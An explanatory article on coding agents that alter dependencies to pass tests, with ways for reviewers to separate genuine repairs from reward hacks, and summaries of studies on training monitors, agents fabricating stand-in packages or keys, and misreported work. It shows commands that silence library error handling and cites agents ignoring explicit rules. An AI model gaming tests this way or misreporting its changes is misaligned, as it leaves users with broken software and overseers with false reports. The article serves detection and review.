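# When a coding agent changes third-party libraries to make tests pass

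## How libraries affect a test result, and why agents change them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands. It reads and edits files and runs the project's tests until it judges the job finished. Most projects depend on libraries, which are packages of code that other people published for general use. When a test fails, the agent can correct the project's own code, which is usually what the user wants, or it can change a library the project uses. Sometimes the library caused the failure and changing it is the right repair, but the test will also pass if the change only stops it from detecting a fault that is still there.

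### What a test result depends on

A test is a short program that calls part of a project and compares the answer with the one its author expected. Here is a small one, for a project that uses NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work:

```python
import numpy as np

# the project's code
def scale(x):
    return x * 1.5

# the test
def test_scale_returns_64_bits():
    assert scale(np.float32(2)).dtype == np.float64
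```

The test calls `scale` with a 32-bit number and requires a 64-bit result, perhaps because later calculations need the precision. It passes with NumPy 1.26 but fails with NumPy 2.0, although neither the function nor the test has changed, because multiplying a 32-bit NumPy number by an ordinary Python number now gives a 32-bit result. The NumPy 2.0.0 release notes list "changes to type promotion rules", which determine a result's precision, among the breaking changes in the library's first major release since 2006.

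The outcome therefore depends on the project's code *c*, the test *t* and the installed versions of the libraries *L*. Write it as *r* = *f*(*c*, *t*, *L*), where *r* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. (The version of Python and the operating system matter too, but less often.)

Projects have ordinary reasons to need a particular *L*. The Python documentation's *Virtual Environments and Packages* explains that an application may rely on a bug fix that only some versions contain, or may use an interface that the library has since replaced. Such trouble is widespread around a major release. Three and a half weeks before NumPy 2.0 was due, 21 of the 58 dependent packages that NumPy's developers were tracking had not put out a compatible release (NumPy, 2024).

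### Manifests, lockfiles and the date of installation

A dependency is a third-party library that a project needs in order to run. Direct dependencies are the ones the project asks for by name. Transitive dependencies are the libraries that those libraries need in turn, and according to the *package manager glossary* (2026) they often outnumber the direct ones by a factor of ten or more. The project lists its direct dependencies in a manifest, a file that also gives the range of versions it accepts for each. A manifest can be as short as this:

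```
numpy>=1.24
pandas>=2.0,<3
requests==2.31.0
```

The `numpy` line accepts version 1.24 and everything later. The line for `pandas`, a library for tables of data, adds an upper bound, so that only versions below 3 qualify. The line for `requests`, which fetches web pages, is a pin: it allows exactly one version. An installer, in Python usually a program called pip, reads these lines and looks for a set of versions that satisfies all of them together, normally preferring the newest. What it finds depends on the day. Suppose two people start from empty environments with Python 3.12:

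| Line in the manifest | Installed on 1 April 2024 | Installed on 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `numpy>=1.24` | 1.26.4 | 2.5.0 |
| `pandas>=2.0,<3` | 2.2.1 | the newest release below 3 |
| `requests==2.31.0` | 2.31.0 | 2.31.0 |

The 2024 versions match a list in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. NumPy 2.5.0, released on 21 June 2026, dropped support for Python 3.11 (NumPy, 2026), so a colleague still on 3.11 who installed NumPy that day would have got an older version. The test of `scale` passes in the first environment and fails in the second, although the repository is identical in both.

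The three lines also install eleven libraries in total, because some libraries need others. In the Handbook's list, `requests` comes with certifi, charset-normalizer, idna and urllib3. `pandas` comes with python-dateutil, pytz and tzdata, and python-dateutil needs a library called six. The pin on `requests` fixes only the version of `requests` itself, so the version of urllib3 can still change from one installation to the next.

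A lockfile records the exact version of every installed library, including transitive ones. It often also includes a hash of each package's contents, a short fingerprint that reveals any alteration. According to the *package manager glossary*, a pin restricts which versions the installer may choose, while a lockfile records the versions it chose. An agent can therefore switch a project to another version of a library by editing only the lockfile, as long as the new version is within the range the manifest accepts.

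Test results can also depend on when an environment was set up. According to the Python documentation's *Installing Python Modules*, pip normally leaves a suitable installed version alone until someone asks for an upgrade. Two developers with identical repositories can therefore get different test results because one of them installed the libraries two years earlier.

### Where Python finds a library

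When a program reaches the line `import requests`, Python first checks the modules built into the interpreter. It then searches a list of directories called `sys.path`, in order, and loads the first match. According to *Modules* in the Python documentation, the list starts with the directory of the running script, followed by any directories the user has named in the `PYTHONPATH` setting, and then the defaults, which by convention include `site-packages`, where pip puts libraries. So if a file called `requests.py` is in the same directory as the script, Python loads that file instead of the real library.

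Most projects keep their own `site-packages` inside a virtual environment, a directory that holds a Python installation and the libraries for one project. An environment can have at most one importable version of each library (Python Packaging User Guide, *Glossary*, "working set"). Downgrading NumPy for one test therefore downgrades it for all the other tests and for the application.

The virtual environment often sits inside the project's folder, under the name `.venv`, but it is not part of the repository, the collection of files whose history the project keeps, usually with Git. Debian's copy of the documentation for Python's `venv` tool describes such environments as disposable and "not checked into source control systems such as Git". Reviewers mostly read a diff, which shows the lines that changed in the repository. Changes to the installed copy of a library, the files that the interpreter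 loads, don't appear in the diff, so an agent could rewrite half of `requests` and still submit an empty diff.

### Three ways to change a library

The plainest way is to install another version. This command, which the Python documentation uses as an example, replaces whatever `requests` is there with an old one:

```
python -m pip install requests==2.6.0
```

The diff shows nothing unless the agent also edits the manifest or the lockfile.

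An agent can instead keep the version and edit the installed files. Programs that use `requests` call a function named `raise_for_status` to turn a server's error reply into an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some other code handles it. The following command replaces one word in the library's source:

```
sed -i 's/raise HTTPError/return HTTPError/' .venv/lib/python3.12/site-packages/requests/models.py
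```

After the change, the function returns the error instead of raising it, and a program that ignores the returned value continues as though the download had worked. pip still reports the same version number for `requests` as before.

Monkeypatching has the same effect without changing any of the library's files. It replaces a function in memory while the program runs:

```python
requests.Response.raise_for_status = lambda self: None
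```

This works because Python loads each module once per session and allows outside code to reassign the names in it, as the Python documentation explains. After that line runs, every part of the program that calls `raise_for_status` gets the replacement until the process ends. If the agent puts the line in a file in the repository, the diff will contain it, but people may not notice one line in a test configuration file.

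### What training on test results rewards

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides a coding agent into a language model and a harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness puts the task in a history and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool request, such as running a command or editing a file, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the history and sends the updated history back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. The trajectory is the full record of commands, edits, outputs and stated reasoning. The deliverable is what the agent hands over for others to use, usually a change to the repository. A separate program, the grader, decides whether the work passes, usually by running tests. These are often held-out tests, which the agent cannot see.

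Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the steps of its successful attempts more likely. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes a pipeline that builds such tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to public projects. The pipeline splits an accepted change into the fix and the accompanying tests, returns the repository to its state before the fix, and packs it into a container with a script that runs the tests. A task is valid only if the script fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The model then gets the old code and a description of the problem, and its reward depends on whether the script passes.

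The method works for very large numbers of tasks because no human has to review anything. But in the formula above, a change in *r* from 0 to 1 doesn't show whether *c*, *t* or *L* changed. In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the reward for the whole attempt applies to every step in it, so a command that installs `numpy<2` is reinforced as much as a corrected `scale` that converts its input to 64 bits. The downgrade takes one command, while porting a large project to NumPy 2 may take hundreds of edits, so a model that is trying things out will probably find the downgrade first.

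A reward hack gets a passing result without doing what the task asked for. *The Verification Horizon* classes it as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes. Ordinary false positives pass because the tests check too little, whereas in a reward hack the agent's own actions cause the false pass. The paper's list of suspect behaviour includes changes to "dependency pins", along with altered timeouts and test selection, as tampering with the evaluation. False negatives, correct solutions that fail, also do damage. A grader that failed every attempt in which a library changed would penalise honest repairs, and the model would learn from those wrong failures too.

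Whether such a change earns the reward depends on where the grader runs the tests. If it uses the environment the agent worked in, all three kinds of change can count. If it applies the agent's diff in a fresh environment, a `pip install` alone has no effect, and only changes included in the diff count. In the Qwen Team's hardened training environments, 41% of attempts that tampered with the evaluation passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. This suggests that tampering did not help there, though the category is broad, and agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing.

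Even after this hardening, when the team trained a model without monitoring its behaviour, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts, mostly of other kinds, such as looking up the published fix. Gui found that nearly every model tested searched for leaked answers on hard problems, in some cases among the installed packages, and thinks the models learned this shortcut in training. Gui inferred this from finished models without observing their training, but the Qwen Team's result makes it more plausible.

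*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on repositories that needed a package the agents could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it sat on a company server they could not reach. An honest agent could only report failure. Most of the agents wrote and installed a stand-in with the missing package's name, after which the tests passed, and the two systems under study mostly recorded a success. One agent repeated an explicit rule against doing this, then reasoned that it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

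Changing libraries to make tests pass is often legitimate, because supplying what a project needs can be the whole job. When Ralf Gommers of the NumPy project announced the release date of version 2.0, he advised users who could not adapt in time to "temporarily add `numpy<2` constraints in the relevant places". An agent asked to get an old release of an application running again is right to follow that advice. But an agent asked to move the application to NumPy 2 can add the same constraint and pass every existing test without doing any of the migration. Since the edit and the test result are the same in both cases, a reviewer or grader needs other evidence to tell the repair from the hack.

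## Five questions that separate a repair from a hack

A reviewer who finds a version bound such as `numpy<2` in an agent's work can usually tell whether it is a repair or a hack by asking five questions in order. The first question is about the task, because the task determines what counts as a repair.

| Question | Where to look | What settles it against the agent | What only raises suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
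| 1. What did the task ask for? | The request and any issue it links to | The change rules out the thing requested | A pin or downgrade that nobody mentioned |
| 2. Does the test still exercise the behaviour it was written to check? | The test, its history, and the code that runs when it calls the library | The test passes with the fault still present | An edited or skipped test, or a replaced function |
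| 3. Will the change reach the people who use the deliverable? | The diff, and a run in a clean environment, one the agent has never touched | Users have the fault, and the repair exists only on the agent's machine | A change only in test configuration |
| 4. Was the agent allowed to change this? | Rules in the request and the repository, and the commands the agent ran | An explicit rule against it | No rule, but a change well beyond the task |
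| 5. Did it say what it did? | The final message and commit message, compared with the commands | A false account | An account that omits the change |

A bad answer about the task, the test or the users means the pass is false, because the tests succeed but the work is not done. A bad answer about permission or disclosure does not invalidate the result, since the software may still work. The two kinds of finding are worth recording separately because a false pass needs new work, while an undisclosed change may need only a sentence in the commit message.

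In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) kept such separate records for agents working on nine programming problems with defective tests. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited the test files, even if its solution was correct. This definition is broader than the usual one, which excludes correct solutions. Separate validator programs checked whether the solution was correct. Two models, working independently, wrote the validators from the problem statements, and the two sets had no genuine disagreement over 424 disputed runs.

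### One line under two requests

Flask, a Python library for building web applications, depends on Werkzeug, which handles the details of web requests. A group called Pallets maintains both. According to Pallets' *Changes* for Werkzeug, version 2.3.0 deprecated nearly everything in the module `werkzeug.urls` in April 2023, meaning that the functions still worked but would later be removed. On 30 September, version 3.0.0 removed the deprecated code, including `url_quote`, which makes text safe to put in a web address.

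Flask 2.2.2 imports `url_quote` as it starts. Pallets' *Changes* for Flask gives that version's requirement as Werkzeug 2.2.2 or later, and there was no upper bound. New installations therefore picked up Werkzeug 3 and stopped with this error, which a user of Flask 2.2.2 reported in DepScope's *Why did Flask start failing with "ImportError"*:

```
ImportError: cannot import name 'url_quote' from 'werkzeug.urls'
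```

People ran into it without touching anything relevant. In *Heads up about breaking change in library used by Flask*, a developer describes adding a couple of lines to `robots.txt`, a file of instructions for search engines, then redeploying the application and finding that it would not load. Pinning Werkzeug to 2.3.7 fixed the problem.

Suppose an agent adds the second of these lines to an application's manifest:

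```
Flask==2.2.2
Werkzeug<3
```

If the request was "the build broke overnight, please get it working again", the line is a repair because it restores a combination that used to work. It also fits the advice in *Why doesn't flask set an upper bound for any dependencies?*, a discussion on Flask's GitHub page. A reply there tells application developers to pin their transitive dependencies so they don't end up with "flask 2 + werkzeug 3".

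If the request was "make the application support Werkzeug 3", the same line excludes the version the user asked for, and the tests pass because they still run with Werkzeug 2. Supporting Werkzeug 3 means moving to a Flask release that works with it, such as Flask 3.0.0, which requires it, and then fixing whatever breaks in the application. Those fixes can take substantial work because Flask 2.3.0 had already removed several features, including the `before_first_request` decorator that some applications used for their setup code. Flask itself needed only a small change to replace the missing function. A later version of the *Source code for flask.app* imports `quote` from Python's `urllib.parse` instead.

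Held-out tests can be designed to enforce a request for an upgrade. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 203 upgrade tasks from real projects. It includes a task only if the human developers' repair failed the held-out tests when the library stayed at its old version, so an agent that holds the library back will normally fail. An agent that attempts the upgrade honestly may well fail too, since the best of the ten agent setups tested, which used GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the tasks.

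### What the test still checks

A test can change a lot and still check the same thing. Flask-Login, which manages user logins, had tests that read cookies from `cookie_jar._cookies`, a private part of Werkzeug's test client that Werkzeug 2.3 replaced. Sha (2023), in *flask 3.0 compatibility*, rewrote the tests to call a new public method, `get_cookie`. They still look for a cookie with the right name, domain, path and expiry date. The patch also comments out a step that deleted the user's session between two requests. Without that step, the test probably no longer covers someone who returns with only the long-lived "remember me" cookie. A reviewer could reasonably accept the patch and ask about that line.

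Replaced functions need closer reading. Werkzeug 3 also removed `url_decode`, which older versions of Flask-Login imported, and Nixellion, in *Too many values to unpack*, posted a workaround that includes this line:

```python
werkzeug.urls.url_decode = werkzeug.urls.unquote
```

The import now succeeds. However, according to Pallets' *URL Helpers*, `url_decode` parses a query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, and returns a `MultiDict`, a kind of dictionary. Given `affil=cgnu`, `url_decode` returns a dictionary in which `affil` has the value `cgnu`, while its replacement, `unquote`, returns the same text unchanged. If the program then tries to add an entry for the page to show after login, it crashes, because Python does not allow assigning entries in text. Flask-Login has a test for this case, which checks for the address `/login?affil=cgnu&next=%2Fprotected`. If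 a project's tests only check that the application starts, they would pass with the workaround in place.

The most direct check is to put the original fault back and run the test. If the test still passes, it no longer checks for that fault. Running the tests with both the old and new versions of the library can provide more evidence.

Skipped tests are harder to classify. In October 2023 the developers of Flask-DigestAuth, a login library, set tests to be skipped when the installed Flask-Login did not work with the installed Werkzeug, according to the library's *Change Log*. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that planned to add a marker to the web browser qutebrowser to skip tests on versions of an underlying library where a feature did not work. The Qwen Team lists the case under tampering but adds that such changes "must be distinguished from legitimate compatibility gating".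 It is safe for a grader to count a skipped test as no evidence, because the skip hides the failure if the task was to make the skipped combination work.

### Whether the repair reaches the users

An agent could open the installed copy of Flask 2.2.2 and replace the broken import with the one from `urllib.parse`. This is essentially the change Flask's maintainers made, and it works. But the edit is in `site-packages`, so the next person to install Flask 2.2.2 gets the old line and the same error. If the task was to repair the application for everyone, the agent hasn't done it, even though its code is correct and the tests pass.

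A local change can also be the whole repair. If the lockfile already specifies Werkzeug 2.3.7 and only the agent's machine has version 3, installing the locked version fixes the only broken installation, and the diff should be empty. So the reviewer has to find out where the fault is. In the DepScope case, the application ran normally when its developer started it directly and failed only under pytest, the program that ran its tests, probably because the two used different installations. Installing the submitted project in a clean environment and running the tests there usually shows whether the fault is in the project or only on one machine.

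It also matters who uses the code. An upper bound in an application's manifest affects only that application. The same bound in Flask-Login's manifest would have kept every application that uses Flask-Login from moving to Flask 3, because Flask 3 requires Werkzeug 3. That is why the reply in the Flask discussion recommends pinning for applications but not for libraries.

### Permission and disclosure

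An instruction such as "do not change dependency versions" means the agent lacked permission, as long as it appeared somewhere the agent should have read. Most requests contain no such rule, so a reviewer usually has to judge by what the task normally involves. Nearly every task involves installing the libraries listed in the manifest. Downgrading a library shared with other projects on the same machine is much harder to justify, but without a rule against it, the change is only grounds for suspicion.

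A change can produce a false pass even when no rule forbids it. In one of Matter's experiments, a test compared a signature with a value derived from a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a replacement package that returned the invented key and changed the expected signature in the test to match. Its instructions did not forbid any of this, but the test no longer checked the signature against the real key.

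To judge disclosure, the reviewer compares the agent's account with the commands it ran. If the agent only restricted Werkzeug to versions below 3, "Updated the application for Werkzeug 3" is false. "Fixed the failing import" is true but omits the restriction, the fact the user most needs. If the agent instead writes "I could not complete the migration, so I have held Werkzeug below 3 for now," a grader should still fail the unfinished task, but the agent has misled nobody. Agents can learn or be told to report this way. In Gomez's experiment, a written policy together with a tool for reporting problems cut reward hacking from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%.

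### Hard cases

Some tests pass only because of a library bug. Werkzeug accepted certain invalid parts of web request headers before version 2.3.0 and has ignored them since. If a project's test sends such a header and expects the application to read a value from it, the test fails after an upgrade, and an agent can make it pass by going back to Werkzeug 2.2. The second question is what behaviour the test was written to check, and the reviewer has to look at the test's name and history to answer it. If the test's author mistyped the header, the right repair is to correct it in the test, and the downgrade preserves the mistake. If the project has to serve old devices that really send malformed headers, the test is right, and the application needs its own code to read them. Graders that treat every test edit as tampering will wrongly reject the corrected header. They may also fail correct work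 when the test is at fault. *The Verification Horizon* includes a task whose test required a message with a typo, which a correct solution had no reason to reproduce.

The request "Make the tests pass" does little to answer the first question. People who write it almost always want passing tests as a sign that the software works, but read literally, it also permits deleting the library's error handling. A version bound that restores a working combination is a fair response if the agent explains it, and a reviewer who wanted an upgrade should ask for one. The answers about the test and the users can still reveal a false pass. Vague requests are a bigger problem in training, where there is nobody to ask. In *The Verification Horizon*, one task said only "do-while loop", but its tests also required two features that the request did not mention. The Qwen Team built a model-based judge to remove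 such tasks. On its best settings, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 for spotting whether a request was clear and 0.81 for spotting whether the tests matched it.

A correct pin can hide a second defect. The answer on the DepScope page recommends `Werkzeug==2.2.2`, which fixes the import error. If the application also produces malformed headers, Werkzeug 2.2.2 accepts them and the tests pass. The looser `Werkzeug<3` would have installed a 2.3 release, which still contains `url_quote` but ignores the malformed parts, so a test would probably have exposed the defect. The pin still repairs the failure the user reported, and nothing suggests a hack. But the passing tests are weaker evidence that the application works than they seem, which gives a reviewer good reason to prefer `Werkzeug<3`.

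The mildest case is a sound change that the agent never mentioned. Suppose it added `Werkzeug<3` to fix a broken build, the application works in a clean environment, and the final message says only that the tests pass. A reviewer should accept the patch but ask for a comment explaining the bound, because otherwise a maintainer who finds it two years later may be afraid to remove it. The omission is weak evidence of concealment, since agents leave many harmless details out of their summaries and this change is visible in the diff. An unmentioned edit under `site-packages` is more worrying, because the agent's summary may be the only way anyone would learn about it.

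### Outcome and intent

Two agents that both submit `Werkzeug<3` to fix the broken build may not deserve the same verdict. One might have read the error and the release notes to work out which version removed `url_quote`, while the other installed older and older versions until the tests passed.

It seems largely right to judge a patch by its outcome alone. Users run the software and never see how the agent arrived at it. Identical patches behave identically, and anyone can repeat a check on a patch, whereas claims about motives are hard to verify. But the outcome has to mean more than a passing test. Luo and colleagues mention an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify that passed the existing safety checks and then failed after deployment, affecting users. Judging the outcome properly therefore requires answers about the task, the test and the users. And if the agent ignored an explicit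 ban, the agent's user needs to know, however good the result.

Intent is an unreliable standard for judging the patch itself. Others would use it because "hack" implies a purpose and because an agent that tried to fool one grader may try to fool the next. If the trajectory shows a plan to get past the tests, a reviewer does have reason to inspect the agent's other work. But the agent in Matter's study that described its stand-in package as "providing the missing dependency" may have meant it, and the package was still fake. An agent whose reasoning looks cynical can also submit a correct bound. Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence of intent. Gomez cites research in which models used information that they never mentioned in their reasoning.

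A reviewer rarely needs to determine the agent's intent, because none of the five questions is about motive. Reviewers can usually answer the questions about the result by checking the request, the diff and a clean installation. They can answer the one about permission by checking the rules and the command history. They can also detect a false account by comparing it with the commands, whether the agent meant to deceive or lost track of what it had done.

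Training is different, because a reward affects what the model does on later tasks. Rewarding the two agents equally strengthens the habit of downgrading until the tests pass, which produces a false pass when a user asks for an upgrade. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes the same difficulty with leaked solutions, where an agent that copies a published fix can pass the tests without showing that it worked out the repair. Trainers need to know how the agent chose the change, and whether it would have made the same change if that had defeated the request. This is the practical part of intent, and the final patch contains almost no evidence of it.

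The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that checked whole trajectories during training and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. It mainly targeted searches for published fixes. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Both figures depend on the monitor, so any shortcuts it missed would count as clean passes. But if the monitor is even roughly accurate, the rise in clean passes is too large to come only from relabelling.

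Basing such a penalty on the model's stated reasons is risky. Gomez cites evidence that monitoring a model's reasoning can promote obfuscation, and a model that loses reward for writing "I'll downgrade this to get past the test" may learn to downgrade without writing it. Commands and edits are harder to leave out of the record. If an agent installs five successively older versions without looking at the error message in between, that is good evidence of how it chose its version, whatever reasons it gave.

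## Running the tests with old and new versions

To find out whether a library caused a failure, a reviewer can run the same tests with the old and new versions of the library. Repeating both runs with the agent's code change in place, for a total of four runs, shows what that change did.

The reviewer first has to take the agent's patch apart, because it may mix changes to the project's code, the tests and the manifest. If the line `numpy<2` stays in the manifest, the installer may put NumPy 1 into the environment meant for NumPy 2, and the two versions will seem to behave alike. If an edited test stays in, a new pass could come from the code or from the edit. So the four runs use only the agent's code change, with the original tests and with library versions that the reviewer sets by hand:

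```
python3.12 -m venv /tmp/numpy1
/tmp/numpy1/bin/python -m pip install numpy==1.26.4 pytest
python3.12 -m venv /tmp/numpy2
/tmp/numpy2/bin/python -m pip install numpy==2.0.0 pytest

/tmp/numpy1/bin/python -m pytest
/tmp/numpy2/bin/python -m pytest
```

The last two commands run the tests. The reviewer runs them once in a copy of the repository without the agent's change and once in a copy with it.

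Ideally the two environments differ only in the version of the library being tested. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) defines a breaking commit as one that changes only the version of a dependency and causes the build to fail. Changing only one library can be hard. NumPy 2.0 broke binary compatibility, so libraries compiled for NumPy 1 may not load with it. If the project also uses pandas, the reviewer can install pandas 2.2.2 in both environments, since that release works with either version of NumPy. Java projects need a fresh build for each library version. According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, the Java compiler copies a library's constants into the project's compiled files, so old values can remain after the library changes.

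### What the original code shows

Suppose a sensor stores each temperature in one byte, as the number of degrees above 200 kelvin, and a project converts the readings back:

```python
import numpy as np

# the project's code
def kelvin(raw):
    return raw + 200

# the test
def test_kelvin():
    assert kelvin(np.uint8(100)) == 300
```

The type `np.uint8` holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. When a sum comes to 300, NumPy 1 moves it into a larger type and returns 300. NumPy 2 keeps it in eight bits, where the count restarts at 0 after 255, and returns 300 − 256 = 44. If the sum is a temperature in kelvin, the result changes from about 27 °C to about −229 °C.

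Berg (2021), in *NEP 50*, the design document behind this change, proposed that the value of a number should never influence the type of a result. The final text, which Debian's *nep-0050-scalar-promotion.rst* reproduces, confirms both answers and adds that NumPy 2 gives a warning. It also contains examples of other patterns that a reviewer may meet when running the original code:

| With NumPy 1 | With NumPy 2 | Likely cause | A test that behaves this way |
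|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The new version changed something the project relies on | `np.uint8(100) + 200` should equal 300 |
| Fails | Fails | The project's code, the test, or something else that both runs share | `np.array([100], dtype=np.uint8) + 200` should equal 300 |
| Fails | Passes | The project needs something that only the new version does | `np.float32(1/3)` should equal `1/3` |
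| Passes | Passes | Something outside the comparison, such as a damaged installation or an unreliable test | |

The array in the table gives 44 with both versions because NumPy 1 already kept arrays of small integers in eight bits. A project that adds 200 to such an array had the fault before the upgrade, so an agent that blames the upgrade is wrong. When both runs pass, it is worth repeating them a few times and then checking the environment where the agent saw the failure.

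If a test passes with the old version of a library and fails with the new one, this suggests that the upgrade caused the failure, but the project's own code may not need to change. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) describes a Java project that moved to a new version of jackson-databind, a library for reading and writing data. All 16 tests run after the upgrade failed with the same error, because jackson-databind referred to a class that was missing from the installed version of jackson-core, one of its dependencies. In a case like this, the right repair may be to install a matching version of jackson-core.

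### Removed interfaces, changed types and changed behaviour

Once the upgrade is known to be the cause, the next step is to find out what changed in the library, because that determines how easy the fault is to see and how to fix it.

A removed interface is usually the easiest change to find. NumPy 2.0 deprecated, removed or moved about 100 names, including `np.product`, and a program that calls it stops with an error containing the missing name. The replacement, `np.prod`, also exists in NumPy 1, so the repaired code works with both versions. In compiled languages, the failure comes before any test runs. Reyes and colleagues describe a Java method, `newInstance()`, that took no arguments in one version of a library but required at least one in a later version. The compiler's error message listed the method's four remaining forms.

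When a type changes, the function still exists but accepts or returns a different kind of value. Compilers for languages such as Go reject code that mixes the types. Python normally doesn't check, so the program keeps running. For example, `np.uint8(1) + 2` equals 3 in both versions of NumPy, but the result is a 64-bit integer in one and an 8-bit integer in the other. Only a test that checks the type will fail.

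Changed behaviour is the hardest to trace, because the code compiles, loads and runs. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lodash, a JavaScript library. In version 3.10.1, calling `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned a list of three random elements. Version 4.17.21 ignores the count and returns a single element. A chat-bot plugin that used the function to choose venues for a coffee poll ended up with an empty list and failed six tests, and the error messages named only the test file.

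One change to a library can produce all of these symptoms. Under the new NumPy rules, adding 2 to `np.uint8(1)` changes only the type, adding 200 to `np.uint8(100)` gives a wrong number, and adding 300 to `np.uint8(1)` raises an exception because 300 does not fit in eight bits. The design document calls the wrong number "One of the most dangerous changes maybe". According to NumPy's documentation on type promotion, NumPy gives an overflow warning for single numbers but not for arrays.

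Sometimes a reviewer can switch on a single change without the rest of the upgrade. NumPy 1.24 and the later 1.x releases have a trial setting for the new type rules:

```
NPY_PROMOTION_STATE=weak /tmp/numpy1/bin/python -m pytest
```

If `test_kelvin` fails with NumPy 1.26.4 under this setting and passes without it, the type rules are the cause.

Few libraries offer such a switch. Chen and colleagues built BBCFixer, a tool that works without one. It runs the failing test with each version and records every call into the library, with its arguments and return value. It then compares the two records and ranks the calls whose return values differ. In their illustration, `format_date` returns `2026-08-11` with the old version and `11/08/2026` with the new one. A later call to `render` also returns a different value, but only because it receives the changed date. Both calls come from the same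 file, so the tool picks the earlier one, `format_date`, and searches the differences between the two library versions for lines that mention it. In the 100 cases they collected, those differences had a median length of 115,866 lines, too much for an agent or a person to read. Agents given this evidence passed up to 17% more often than agents without it.

### Three responses to the NumPy failure

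An agent that has to make `test_kelvin` pass could go back to NumPy 1, convert the reading to an ordinary Python integer before adding, or change the expected value to 44. All three make the test pass on the agent's machine.

| Response | Value the test expects | With NumPy 1 | With NumPy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 300, passes | 44, fails |
| Go back to NumPy 1 | 300 | 300, passes | 44, fails |
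| Return `int(raw) + 200` | 300 | 300, passes | 300, passes |
| Change the expected value | 44 | 300, fails | 44, passes |
| Change the expected value, with the original test restored | 300 | 300, passes | 44, fails |

Going back to NumPy 1 gives the same results as doing nothing, because it leaves the project's code unchanged. As with `Werkzeug<3`, whether this counts as a repair depends on the request, and there can be good reasons to choose an older version.

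Converting to a Python integer before adding fixes the function. Python integers have no upper limit, so the sum is 300 with either version of NumPy. NumPy's migration guide for version 2.0 recommends `int()` for this kind of problem.

The edited test fails with the old version and passes with the new one, but many legitimate repairs produce the same results. Apache TinkerPop's *TinkerPop Upgrade Information* (2025) describes one. Version 3.8.0 of TinkerPop, a system for querying graph databases, changed the `dateDiff()` step to return milliseconds instead of seconds. For two dates a day apart, the result changed from −86,400 to −86,400,000. A project that needs seconds must now divide by 1,000, and the corrected code gives wrong answers with the old version. The reviewer can distinguish this repair from the sensor case by restoring the original test. With the new library, the project that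 divides by 1,000 passes its original test, whereas the sensor project fails because `kelvin` still returns 44.

A change that fails the original test is not always a hack. Chen and colleagues point out that a library's developers may have changed its behaviour on purpose, and that tests written for the old behaviour can then reject a correct adaptation. The reviewer therefore has to check where the expected value comes from. The 300 comes from the way the sensor stores temperatures, which no NumPy release can change. But if a test records what a library does, and users are meant to get the library's behaviour, a new expected value can be correct.

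A pass with both versions is also limited evidence. If `test_kelvin` used a reading of 50 instead of 100, the original code would pass with NumPy 1 and NumPy 2, even though every reading above 55 comes out wrong with NumPy 2. According to *Client--Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Raj et al., 2025), projects' tests often miss changes in a library's behaviour because they exercise too little of it or check the results too loosely. The paper also reports that many tests replace the library with a stand-in, which gives the same result whatever version is installed.

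Asking a model to write more tests helps somewhat. Raj and colleagues had models write tests for 89 upgrades known to have broken Java projects, and counted an upgrade as caught when a test passed with the old version and failed with the new one. The best setup caught 27 of the 89, mostly crashes rather than changed results. They used models such as GPT-4o, and newer models would probably catch more.

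### DepBench's four-state check

Luo and colleagues automated a version of this comparison to build DepBench, their benchmark of 203 upgrade tasks. They began with bots such as Dependabot, which open pull requests that propose new library versions. From these they collected 4,660 candidates in which people had to add changes of their own before the project accepted the upgrade. They then split each pull request into three patches:

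- *m*, the changes to manifests and lockfiles
- *c*, the developers' repair of the project's code
- *t*, the changes to tests and the files that tests use

Here *c* and *t* are patches, not the whole code and test as in the earlier formula. In js-wacz, a JavaScript project, *m* updates the library glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The project's source called `glob.sync`, and *c* changes that call to `globSync`, which the new version offers. The test file also called `glob.sync`, to count its sample files, and *t* makes the same change there.

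Write *b* for the project before the upgrade, ⊕ for applying a patch, and Ω for installing, building and testing the result. A candidate becomes a task only if all four of these hold:

```
Ω(b)             = pass
Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ t)     = fail
Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t) = pass
Ω(b ⊕ c ⊕ t)     = fail
```

The first line requires the project to be healthy at the start. The second requires the upgrade to break something that the new tests can detect, and the third requires the developers' repair to fix what broke. The last line repeats the rule that the repair must fail the new tests with the old library. This rule also excludes pull requests whose tests check an unrelated bug fix merged along with the upgrade. Compilation errors, crashes and failed tests count as failures, but network faults and similar infrastructure problems do not.

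Luo and colleagues also reviewed doubtful test changes by hand and with a language model, and removed those unrelated to the upgrade. The final set has 68 tasks in JavaScript, 65 in Java, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust and 10 in Python.

An agent gets *b* and an instruction to upgrade, but not *c*, and *t* serves as the held-out tests. Luo and colleagues ran ten configurations, each a model in a particular harness, once on every task. Models then labelled the failed runs by cause, and two of the labels bear on hacks:

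| Model | Harness | Passed, of 203 | Failed, no upgrade attempted | Failed, test tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot CLI | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 81 | 24 | 4 |
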